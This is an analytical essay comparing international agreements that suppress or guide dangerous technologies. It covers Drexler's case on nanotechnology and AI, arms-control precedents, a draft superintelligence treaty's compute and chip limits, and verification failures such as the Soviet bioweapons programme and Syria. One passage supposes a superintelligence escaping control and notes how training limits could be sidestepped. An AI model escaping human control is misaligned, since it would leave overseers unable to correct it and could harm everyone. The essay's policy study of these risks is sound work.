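# International Agreements to Guide or to Suppress Dangerous Technologies

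## Drexler's argument of 1986

In international agreements on dangerous technologies, states promise one another to limit what they develop, build or use. Under a suppression agreement, states agree not to develop a certain capability, permanently or until further notice. A guidance agreement lets the technology advance but governs the order and pace of the advances, the safeguards that go with them, or how states share them. For example, states that promise never to build a certain weapon are trying to suppress it, while states that promise to build it only after testing a defence against it are guiding it.

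In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* for guiding the development of both advanced artificial intelligence and machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected each to give enormous power to whichever state reached it first, and he asked what citizens could do. "Pressure for the right kinds of international agreements will make our path safer", he wrote, but "agreements simply to suppress dangerous advances apparently won't work". The sentence comes midway through a chapter that considers eight strategies and rejects most of them.

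### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler divided technology into two styles. In the first, which has produced everything from flint axes to silicon chips, people handle atoms in bulk, trillions at a time. In the second, which is nanotechnology in his sense of the word, they would handle atoms individually. Its central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that engineers could program to build almost any molecular structure from simpler chemical parts. It would work rather like an enzyme on the end of a robot arm, gripping the object under construction, positioning a small reactive molecule so that it bonds at a chosen spot, and repeating this until the object is complete.

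Drexler modeled assemblers on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins by following instructions carried on RNA. Engineers would first design proteins to serve as the parts of crude machines, then use those machines to build better ones out of tougher material. He expected this to take ten to fifty years. An assembler could build almost anything its designers could specify, including another assembler. A machine that copies itself is a replicating assembler, or replicator, and a small number of them could become abundant in days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical work, cautions against overstating Drexler's claim about what assemblers could build, since the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a heading, and Drexler conceded that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

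Whether anyone can build such a thing is in dispute. Drexler based his case on two observations, that every living cell contains working molecular machines and that engineers can combine parts with such basic functions into complex machines. A critique in Whole Earth Review (1990) used the phrase "cult of Nanotechnology". Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, called the idea impossible in an exchange of letters with Drexler that appeared in 2003. Drexler (2006) replied in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, that Smalley had refuted only the fantasies of the popular press. According to the same edition, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the concept in 2006, found that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and asked for experiments. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgment at last,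 but it left the question of feasibility largely unresolved.

Drexler also changed the design, and by 2006 he saw no need for tiny self-replicating machines and described desktop-sized factories instead. In a conversation recorded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), he distinguished the manufacturing described in his first book from that in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Neither kind has much to do with most of what is now called nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy points out in its own review that products such as carbon nanotubes and folded DNA do not allow anyone to manufacture large objects under program control.

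Drexler's argument about agreements concerns what states should do if assemblers, or AI systems with comparable effects, become feasible.

### One strategic problem

Drexler feared both accidents and abuse. The book became famous for one such accident, "gray goo", in which tough, omnivorous replicators escape, multiply and reduce the biosphere to dust. He took much of this back in a 1990 afterword. He argued that a replicator designed to work in a vat of special fluids would no more survive in nature than a car could refuel itself from tree sap, so making a dangerous one would require deliberate and difficult engineering. He now thought that abuse was the enormous problem.

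Drexler proposed a single strategy for nanotechnology and AI because he saw a similar potential for abuse in both. Either could bring sudden military breakthroughs. A state with replicators could build vast quantities of advanced weapons within days, using designs prepared before the replicators existed. A state with AI systems able to build better AI systems could set off "an explosion of capability" whose effects nobody could anticipate. Each technology would also speed up the other, because automated engineering would help design assemblers faster and assemblers would make computers far smaller and faster.

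Drexler compared nanotechnology and AI with nuclear weapons and thought that both were worse. He argued that devastating the Earth with bombs takes masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, whereas a single replicator speck made of ordinary elements would be enough. Even the most ruthless police cannot govern a country with bombs, but a state could use nanomachines and AI to spy on its population, drug it and hold territory. A state with capable robots might not need its people as workers or soldiers, and Drexler thought that a totalitarian state might then kill them. He concluded that the world must not let an oppressive state develop these technologies first. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a later draft paper from the University of Maryland, also contrasts nanotechnology and AI with nuclear explosives, which had at least produced a stalemate.

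Drexler finished the book in 1985, when the Soviet Union was the obvious rival. He used the term "leading force" for whoever reached assemblers first, meaning an organisation controlled by some government or group of governments, and he thought the cooperating democracies already held that position. The argument depends less on the Cold War setting than it appears to. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, from a later book on the same subject, describes a race in which Japan is ahead, Europe is second and the United States is catching up, and military programmes still follow, some public and some secret.

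Drexler's argument also relies heavily on the premise that a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. If so, there will unavoidably be a dangerous period when somebody can make the weapon but nobody can yet make the defence. Everything he recommends is meant to shorten that period or to get through it.

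Drexler proposed several ways for the leading force to gain time. It could hand out limited assemblers, which make only the products their builders programmed them to make. It could offer scientists thumb-sized sealed laboratories in which they could build anything. These would let information out but incinerate their contents if anyone broke in. It could also destroy the records of how it made its first crude assemblers. Drexler regarded these tactics as delays, since someone else would eventually succeed independently. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

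### Four ways of stopping

The first strategy in Drexler's twelfth chapter is personal restraint. Individuals can refuse to do research that leads toward dangerous capabilities, and he grants that most will, since most people are not researchers, but others will carry on the work.

Local suppression means lobbying for laws against certain research in a city, a country or an alliance. Drexler rejected it at greater length than any other way of stopping research, apparently because he expected it to be popular. Stopping a local polluter does reduce local pollution, so people would naturally try the same approach on a global danger. But such a movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so its greatest success would clear the way for a more repressive state. He wrote, "Without a total success, a major success would mean disaster for the democracies." He allowed that unilateral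 nuclear disarmament made some degree of sense, because a population can resist an occupier who can threaten it only with bombs. He thought resistance would be hopeless against nanotechnology and AI, even for "a nation of Gandhis". He also expected a local suppression movement to use up activists' energy and turn worried researchers, who might have been allies, into opponents.

A verifiable worldwide ban would avoid this objection, since it would bind every rival. Drexler called it a more promising approach and thought something similar might have a chance with nuclear weapons, but he doubted that it could work here, for two reasons.

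One of Drexler's objections to a ban is that there is no natural stopping point. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets the technology apart from other activities, so negotiators can define it and in principle ban it. Biochemistry, by contrast, leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. Negotiators would have to choose a limit somewhere along the way, and even if they defined it well, every party would still have something to gain by going slightly further.

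Drexler's other reason is that inspection would fail. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors can limit the size of a secret nuclear force even if they cannot rule one out. Replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible, so nobody could be sure that some laboratory, or in the long run some hacker in a basement, was not on the verge of a breakthrough. Drexler does not separate how easily a party can hide a violation from how much it gains from a small one. A state that hides a few warheads gains only those warheads, but a single hidden success with replicators might be decisive, so inspectors could catch nearly every violation and still fail. The basement hacker matters only if a dangerous system can be built with small means. If it needed a very large installation, inspectors would again have something to look for.

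Drexler's doubts about bans apply to technologies that combine vague boundaries, easy concealment and great potency, and they weaken as any of the three diminishes. He did not think that bans fail in general, and he considered a ban on weapons in space more achievable than a ban on nanotechnology, and possibly the best way to reduce risk in the near term.

The last way to stop research is by force. Military pressure from outside cannot solve the inspection problem, so a power that wanted to suppress research everywhere would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons. It would then be a leading technological power with a proven willingness to fight. Drexler asks whether such a power would suppress its own advances, and whether it could watch the whole world forever. If its vigilance slipped, a threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to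 work openly on defences. Unlike the other objections, this one concerns the harm a ban could do after it had succeeded for a while.

### Four ways of going ahead

The opposite course is an all-out unilateral effort. Drexler thought the democracies could not keep such a large project secret for years. Soviet analysts would learn of it and suspect a decisive weapon, and they might advise an attack while one was still possible. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead but combine it with policies that threatened nobody.

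Drexler dismissed a balance of power maintained by a balance of technology, though it would seem the moderate choice, because of the speed of the new technologies. In the past, a country could fall several years behind and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Cooperative development would in principle remove the lag, since the democracies and the Soviet bloc would share their tools and information. Drexler argued that this would be easier to negotiate than arms control. In arms control each side tries to hinder the other, and within each country the people who build arms oppose the people who would limit them. The talks also depend on words that each side has a motive to twist. A joint project gives both sides a common goal and creates work for both, and its engineers share the language of mathematics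 and diagrams. He also observed that inspectors verifying a limit on research would need constant access to the other side's laboratories, a relationship "as close as the most thorough cooperation imaginable". States that could accept such access might as well develop the technology together.

Drexler's evidence is thin. It consists mainly of the joint American and Soviet space flight of the mid-1970s, tentative plans for a joint space station that were dropped when political tension returned, and a general record of technical exchange. None of these projects involved a technology that either government expected to decide a war. He also did not think cooperation would be enough. Two gunmen with drawn weapons are evenly matched, but the one who shoots first still wins. Sharing technology also does not address the dangers from other powers, hobbyists or accidents.

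Drexler's final strategy, which he called a synthesis, combines elements of each of the others to build active shields. These are automated defences that protect somewhat as an immune system does, but cannot be used for attack. Within the democracies, the strategy requires a lead large enough that nobody panics and cuts corners, and trustworthy institutions to manage the breakthroughs and the shields. Toward hostile powers, it requires the democracies to be strong but as unthreatening as possible, by making their institutions as open as their mission allows, giving them objectives that are hard to change, and inviting the Soviet Union to take part. Drexler thought that even a refused invitation would be somewhat reassuring, and that the democracies could proceed without Soviet cooperation if necessary.

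The two parts do not fit together well. Drexler argues in the preceding chapter that shields would hold because the leading force would probably use its temporary military advantage to "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". The shields would then face only what people could gather in secret, not the resources of a rival great power. Yet the strategy toward those rivals depends on convincing them that they have nothing to fear. A government that read both chapters would have reason to doubt the second. The plan to guide the technology in effect includes some suppression, which the leading force would impose on everyone behind it.

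### What he claimed about agreements

The pressure in Drexler's sentence is political pressure from citizens. He has just proposed that people apply local pressure for a worldwide ban, and a page later he writes that pressure from alert activists will be essential, "to help guide advance, not to halt it". He was asking people who were inclined to campaign against dangerous research to campaign for something else.

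Drexler claims that the right agreements "will make our path safer" and that agreements to suppress "won't work". The first claim is about safety and the second is about feasibility, so he is comparing a guidance agreement that holds with a ban that fails. A ban that held might be safer than any guided advance, at least for as long as it lasted. A guidance agreement might fail for the same reasons he gives against bans, since states that agree to postpone a dangerous advance also have to define it and find out whether anyone is cheating. He does not discuss either possibility in the passage.

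Drexler's confidence also varies. He qualifies the sentence with "apparently", and just before it he calls negotiating and enforcing a ban "almost impossible". Later in the chapter he drops the qualification, writing that "we cannot stop these technologies" and counting attempts to block research among the "deadly pseudo-solutions". The earlier, more careful version is the one worth testing. There he says that ordinary verification would fail, which leaves extraordinary verification open, and his remark about inspectors inside every laboratory shows that he could picture it. In the chapter on dangers he grants that universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop independent development indefinitely, but objects that this would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He is therefore mostly claiming that no acceptable form of suppression would work, because any form strict enough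 to work would take away too much freedom. A form of verification that worked without taking away that much freedom would answer his argument.

Drexler never lists the right kinds of agreement. From the rest of the chapter one can put together at least four:

- agreements to hold back particular dangerous advances until defences exist;
- agreements that let other nations inspect the designs, components and production of a shield, so that they can check what it will not do;
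- agreements to build shields jointly, with no more transfer of technology than cooperation and verification require;
- agreements that give rival powers a role in the institutions that manage the breakthroughs.

Limited assemblers suggest a fifth kind of agreement, an exchange in which the leading force shares safe products widely, giving other states less reason to develop the dangerous tools themselves. Drexler describes this as a policy of the leading force and does not mention a treaty. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* later turned the idea into something closer to a rule, under which an experimental device must pass a regulatory inspection before it can become a cheap and widely available product. Drexler also spoke well of a ban on space weapons, so the right kinds of agreement may even include one to suppress a technology, if that technology can be clearly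 defined.

Drexler called holding back particular advances "selective, intelligently targeted delay". The term "selective delay", which comes from this passage, means postponing specific dangerous advances until defences or safeguards against them exist, while other work continues. In its review of the book, Foresight International summarises Drexler as holding that the pace of change cannot be slowed and that foresight must therefore grow. This is a fair account of the chapter that follows, but it leaves out the role he gave to opposition. Oddly, Drexler argued in his 1990 afterword for starting serious development of nanotechnology early. He reasoned that serious debate begins only with serious effort, and that starting early from a poor technological base would make progress slower and the debate longer.

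A temporary pause can belong to either kind of agreement. If states stop work on a capability without saying what would let them resume, they have made a suppression agreement, however short they hope the pause will be. If they stop until a specified safeguard passes a specified test, the pause is a selective delay and belongs to guidance. A pause written as guidance may still work as a ban if nobody knows how to meet its condition, or if a single party can refuse to certify that the others have met it.

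## What an agreement can define and limit

Arms control agreements often use limits with no natural basis. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons, though nothing in physics changes at that yield. The limit was workable because each side could roughly measure the other's tests, and because a side that cheated with a 160-kiloton test would have gained very little. Drexler doubted that negotiators could find a place to stop on the way to nanotechnology or advanced AI, because the steps are small and each brings its own rewards. But going slightly over a limit matters mostly when the limit is close to the danger. Negotiators can set it further back, though the parties then give up more of the useful work in between.

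A limit also has to apply to a distinct material or act that inspectors can recognise. It should forbid few civilian uses, since each one creates a lobby for an exemption. And it should be hard for a party to obey the limit while the danger grows in another way.

### Materials and purposes

Nuclear explosives come closest to having a natural boundary. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. The isotopes of uranium are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes a large industrial plant. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, recalls that in 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr thought the United States could not build a bomb without becoming "one huge factory". Bohr had not foreseen plutonium,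 which reactors make from common uranium, but he was right about the scale of the effort. The boundary survived the discovery of plutonium because plutonium is also a special material that takes large plants to produce. Howard asks whether nanotechnology might have its own equivalent of plutonium, a sudden discovery that makes the weapon much easier to build. Such a discovery might remove the need for large plants.

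Even the nuclear boundary lies close to civilian uses. By the time a plant has made reactor fuel, it has done most of the work of making bomb material, so states allowed enrichment and sent inspectors to watch it. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, concludes from the history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that states will not completely prohibit a technology with important benefits, so he expects bans on nanotechnology and AI to fail. He also points out that a complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would stop research on vaccines. But his examples don't rule out narrower bans. States have never banned microbiology, but in 1972 they agreed to a convention that bans biological weapons and allows the same germs in amounts suited to medical or protective work. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme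 afterwards, but this did not show that the line was in the wrong place.

Like the biological weapons ban, the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons defines what it prohibits by purpose. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other combat functions. Surgical lasers, industrial cutters and military rangefinders remain legal. The protocol does not cover blinding that is a side effect of another legitimate military use. Almost nobody outside an army needs such weapons, and an army gives up little by complying.

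Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. The precedent is weak, as they partly concede. The protocol does not ban developing or testing blinding lasers, so it is not a suppression agreement. A state that broke it would also gain very little, since blinding some enemy soldiers does not win a war. The larger difficulty is that inspectors have to infer a technology's purpose from its design. They may be able to do this for a weapon built for one job, but an assembler or a general AI model has no particular purpose until someone decides how to use it.

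### Launchers and warheads

When negotiators cannot limit a danger directly, they usually limit something that stands in for it. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, did this in 1972. Its limits on offensive weapons applied to launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles), which satellites could count. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 at sea, and could have up to 710 at sea if it retired older missiles. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 at sea on similar terms.

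SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so a country could still increase what its missiles could destroy. By 1972 American engineers could already put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. During the 1970s the United States had three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. If each of its other missiles counts as one warhead, it had roughly 7,300 warheads on the same 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union later put up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles.

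The freeze did not cause this growth. The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970, and its negotiators knew the agreement left these out. But the agreement shows that two governments can respect a limit while the quantity it stands for grows fourfold. The START treaty of 1991, nineteen years after the freeze, counted warheads as well. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads and required each to phase out more than 4,000. The superpowers could tolerate the delay because neither arsenal became decisive in the meantime, whereas Drexler expected replicators or advanced AI to become decisive almost at once.

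### A treaty for inner space

Howard's article sketches two versions of an "Inner Space Treaty" on nanotechnology, one to regulate it and one to abolish it. He drafted both because he thought diplomats would have to choose between the two approaches and could not merge them. He was responding to warnings like that of Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had called in 2000 for people to give up certain kinds of research altogether.

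Howard's regulatory version, adapted from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, would prohibit non-peaceful uses of nanotechnology, including developing, testing or deploying weapons. All states could do peaceful research, and soldiers could take part in it. As with blinding lasers, civilian uses would remain permitted. Many cases are left unresolved, however. Howard describes a $50 million contract under which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was to develop US Army uniforms that could stop bullets and stiffen into a cast around an injury. Armour is not a weapon, but the institute's director spoke of the psychological effect that seemingly invincible soldiers would have on an enemy. Howard asks who would separate defensive from offensive work, and his draft does not settle the question. He also notes that a device that can deliver medicine inside the body could deliver poison.

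Under the abolitionist version, states would refrain from all nanotechnological engineering of atoms and molecules, for any purpose, and a new international organisation would enforce the ban. Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, but the ban would cover an enormous range of work. Howard uses a dictionary definition of nanotechnology that covers work at dimensions below 100 nanometres, and the smallest parts of an ordinary computer chip are now well below that. In a note, he accepts that the same logic would also lead to abolishing nuclear energy and nuclear research. The US Congress had meanwhile voted $604.4 million for nanotechnology in a single year.

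A treaty could forbid only those replicators that could survive in nature, though neither draft draws the line there. Hughes mentions proposed industry standards under which nanomachines would depend on specific resources or have built-in limits on their replication. A ban on replicators that can feed themselves in nature would leave most products legal, especially if, as Drexler later believed, small factories could make them without tiny self-copying machines. Howard was therefore probably wrong that abolition and regulation cannot mix, since one treaty could abolish free-living replicators and regulate everything else. How well this would work depends on how hard it is to convert a replicator that needs special supplies into one that can live without them. If a team could do so in a few weeks, the treaty would allow machines too close to the dangerous kind. Drexler thought in 1990 that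 the conversion would take deliberate and difficult engineering, but nobody has built either kind of machine.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

For AI, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains specific numbers. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so most of the draft limits other things. One clause would have the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

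The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. Compute is easier to count, and large amounts of it require thousands of specialised chips. The draft measures chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia processor. The last column of the table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a rate Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

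| Limit | Rule | What it stands in for | Its effect after four years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations for a new model | Forbidden above this | A general model that might be dangerous | Allows what now takes 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²³ operations of further training for an existing model | Forbidden above this | A large improvement to a model already in circulation | Allows what now takes 8 × 10²⁴ |
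| 10²² operations | Monitoring and prior approval above this | The scale at which models have so far seemed harmless | Leaves unmonitored what now takes 8 × 10²³ |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Larger clusters only in declared, monitored facilities | The time a secret project would need | Nine days for what now takes two years |

The highest threshold, 10²⁴ training operations, is a little below what the leading open models of August 2025 required. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the threshold. Developers have published many of these models and cannot recall them, so the draft limits how much further training anyone may give them. The developer of a new model between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and obtain the consent of both American and Chinese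 inspectors. Nobody would need permission to train a model below 10²².

The chip rule is meant to make these thresholds hard to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which makes them too expensive for most hobbyists. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft also counts memory and the speed of the connections between machines, so that an owner cannot evade the rule by wiring several small clusters together. Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into a declared facility. They would also track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement.

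Better algorithms weaken all of these limits. If a given capability takes C operations today, at the estimated rate it will take C/3ᵗ after t years. Within a year, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-V3. After a little more than four years, a run too small to need any approval could match one that the draft forbids today. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to cut the limit of sixteen chips to about one within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own.

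Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise states that a cap on training compute "will not pause AI development", because training data and algorithms keep improving. Finke assumes this in analyzing how such agreements might end, and does not test it. The claim applies to a cap without restrictions on research. Such a cap would remove the gains from larger training runs but not those from better methods. States that meant to suppress the technology would therefore, in practice, have agreed only to slow it down.

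Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research. Their draft covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and ways to improve how AI chips are made or design more efficient ones. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, which states could not fund, publish or teach. If the restrictions held, algorithms would improve much more slowly than threefold a year, since that rate comes from a period when thousands of people worked on them openly.

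Drexler's objection applies almost fully to the research rules. Officials can count operations and chips, but to enforce these rules they would have to decide which ideas lead toward superintelligence. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and robotics, so long as it does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". But a technique that trains a drug-discovery model more cheaply may well do the same for a general model. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover spellcheckers. However, a definition confined to machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods.

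Limits on training may also have an equivalent of the multiple warhead, because a developer can make a finished model more capable without further training, by letting it work longer on each problem or by having many copies work together. The draft's definition of the methods used to create advanced models leaves out anything that does not alter the model, such as better prompting. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban should cover algorithms for running models as well as for training them, but their list of restricted research does not name algorithms for running models. They acknowledge that such gains could weaken an agreement built around training.

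The draft does include a way to correct its limits, which SALT I lacked. If delay would be dangerous, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to approve the change for it to last longer. Because better algorithms would keep making lower thresholds necessary, the two governments would repeatedly have to agree to give up something they had been allowed to keep, and either could refuse.

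Drexler called AI software intangible and saw nothing on the path to it that negotiators could measure. Large-scale training has since given them something to measure, but how long that measure remains useful depends on how well the research restrictions work, and these are the most vaguely defined part of the draft.

### Definitions in guidance agreements

Agreements that let a technology advance also need to define which uses they permit, what counts as a safeguard, and what a system must do to pass a test. Canada supplied India with a research reactor on condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, avoids this problem by covering "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose.

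Safeguards are harder to specify. The Foresight Institute proposed releasing nanotechnological products after inspection but said little about what the inspectors should look for. Finke describes a trade-off in writing conditions for loosening limits on AI. An accurate condition captures whether the risk has really fallen, but states may disagree about whether anyone has met it. A list of specific technical problems to solve is clearer, but developers could solve them all and still have a dangerous system. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work toward the letter of any condition, whatever its intent. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty. They want their halt to end eventually and suggest signs that it could, such as an established consensus among experts, but they do not specify a test. Without one, their draft is closer to a suppression agreement than to a selective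 delay.

A mistake in a guidance agreement may still do less damage than a mistake in a ban. If a ban has a loophole, someone may develop the forbidden capability in secret, before others have had the chance to study it openly or build defences. If a ban is too broad, the parties lose benefits they could have had safely, and some will want to leave. Under a guidance agreement, work continues under supervision, so regulators can see what the systems do and tighten a test that let a bad one through. Industrial regulation has mostly developed this way, through serious but limited failures.

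This advantage depends on the first failure being survivable. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can allow a superintelligence to escape control even once, and Drexler thought much the same about a dangerous replicator. If they are right, a test that wrongly passes such a system does as much harm as a ban that fails to stop it. Guidance may even leave less room for error, because developers would be working close to the point of danger. A ban can set its limit well below that point, as the draft tries to do at 10²⁴ operations, so it can still work if the estimate of where the danger begins is somewhat wrong.

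## How violations can be detected

Drexler also objected that inspectors enforcing a worldwide ban could not find microscopic replicators or intangible software. An agreement to guide the technology would face the same difficulty.

Verification usually takes five steps. Each state declares its relevant factories, stocks or computers. Cameras, seals and satellites monitor the declared sites, and inspectors visit them to compare the declaration with what is there. Intelligence agencies search for anything the state left out. Someone then judges whether a discrepancy is a violation, an honest mistake or a trivial difference.

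Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. Checking whether it is complete is much harder, because they would have to search everywhere else. Drexler was asking about completeness when he asked how anyone could be sure about "some laboratory somewhere". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tasks for AI and points out that a careful cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. A system that checks declared sites perfectly but seldom finds secret ones will therefore seldom catch such a cheat.

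### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then broke it for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities, plus nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover. Some of these were part of Biopreparat, which was officially a pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

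Other governments noticed parts of the Soviet biological weapons program. Satellites photographed the buildings but could not show what was growing inside. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The West learned the scale of Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. He told American and British specialists what to look for, and when they visited four of its sites in 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, outsiders still could not enter the most important facilities in 2012.

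Microbes are the nearest existing thing to Drexler's replicators, and the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly supports his argument. But the programme had dozens of large sites, which stayed hidden because they operated behind civilian work that used much the same equipment and because Soviet scientists could rarely travel.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their weapons, their production plants and parts of their chemical industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the weapons' destruction. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by August 2025. By then, fourteen states had declared 97 production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

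Syria shows that this system can miss weapons a country does not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW (2026) confirms the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. But the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017. After that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look further. Another report by the OPCW (2026) estimates that more than 100 places may have been involved in the weapons programme. Since March 2025, OPCW staff have visited 20 of them, taken 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents, and the Syrians have handed over more than 50,000 further pages. Similarly, the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, but less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England,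 poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a nerve agent of a type Russia had never declared.

The convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the other member may not refuse. However, no member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026).

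Inspection explains only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Chemical inspectors also have an easier job, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and plants and depots to make and store it, while a few vials of bacteria are enough to restart production. Despite the treaties' differences, undeclared work was discovered in similar ways. Outsiders learned most about the Soviet biological work from a defector and about the Syrian chemical work after a change of government.

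### Why states keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arming is not inherently hard to observe, since a state can always let the other side inspect. But an inspection that shows that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects an attempt in a given period. If τ is below some minimum, the first state does better by cheating. But the access that raises τ also helps the watching state prepare for a war or an arms race, and beyond some maximum it does better by using what it has learned. The two can make a deal only if

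τ(minimum) ≤ τ(maximum).

An agreement needs more monitoring when a secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly and when success would bring a greater advantage. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons add little to a hundred. A ban on a decisive technology is like the limit of zero in this respect. A guidance agreement is easier to monitor only if the parties already have enough capability, or enough defences, that a small secret lead would not matter much.

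In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security organisation. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the organisation was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and the organisation guarded him. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

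This was a failure of judgement, the last step. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The same inference was wrong in Iraq and contributed to a war. Coe and Vaynman claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if inspection had carried no such risk, and that the war would then not have happened. This is harder to establish, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam.

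Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and nobody needed inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen, a problem its naval minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

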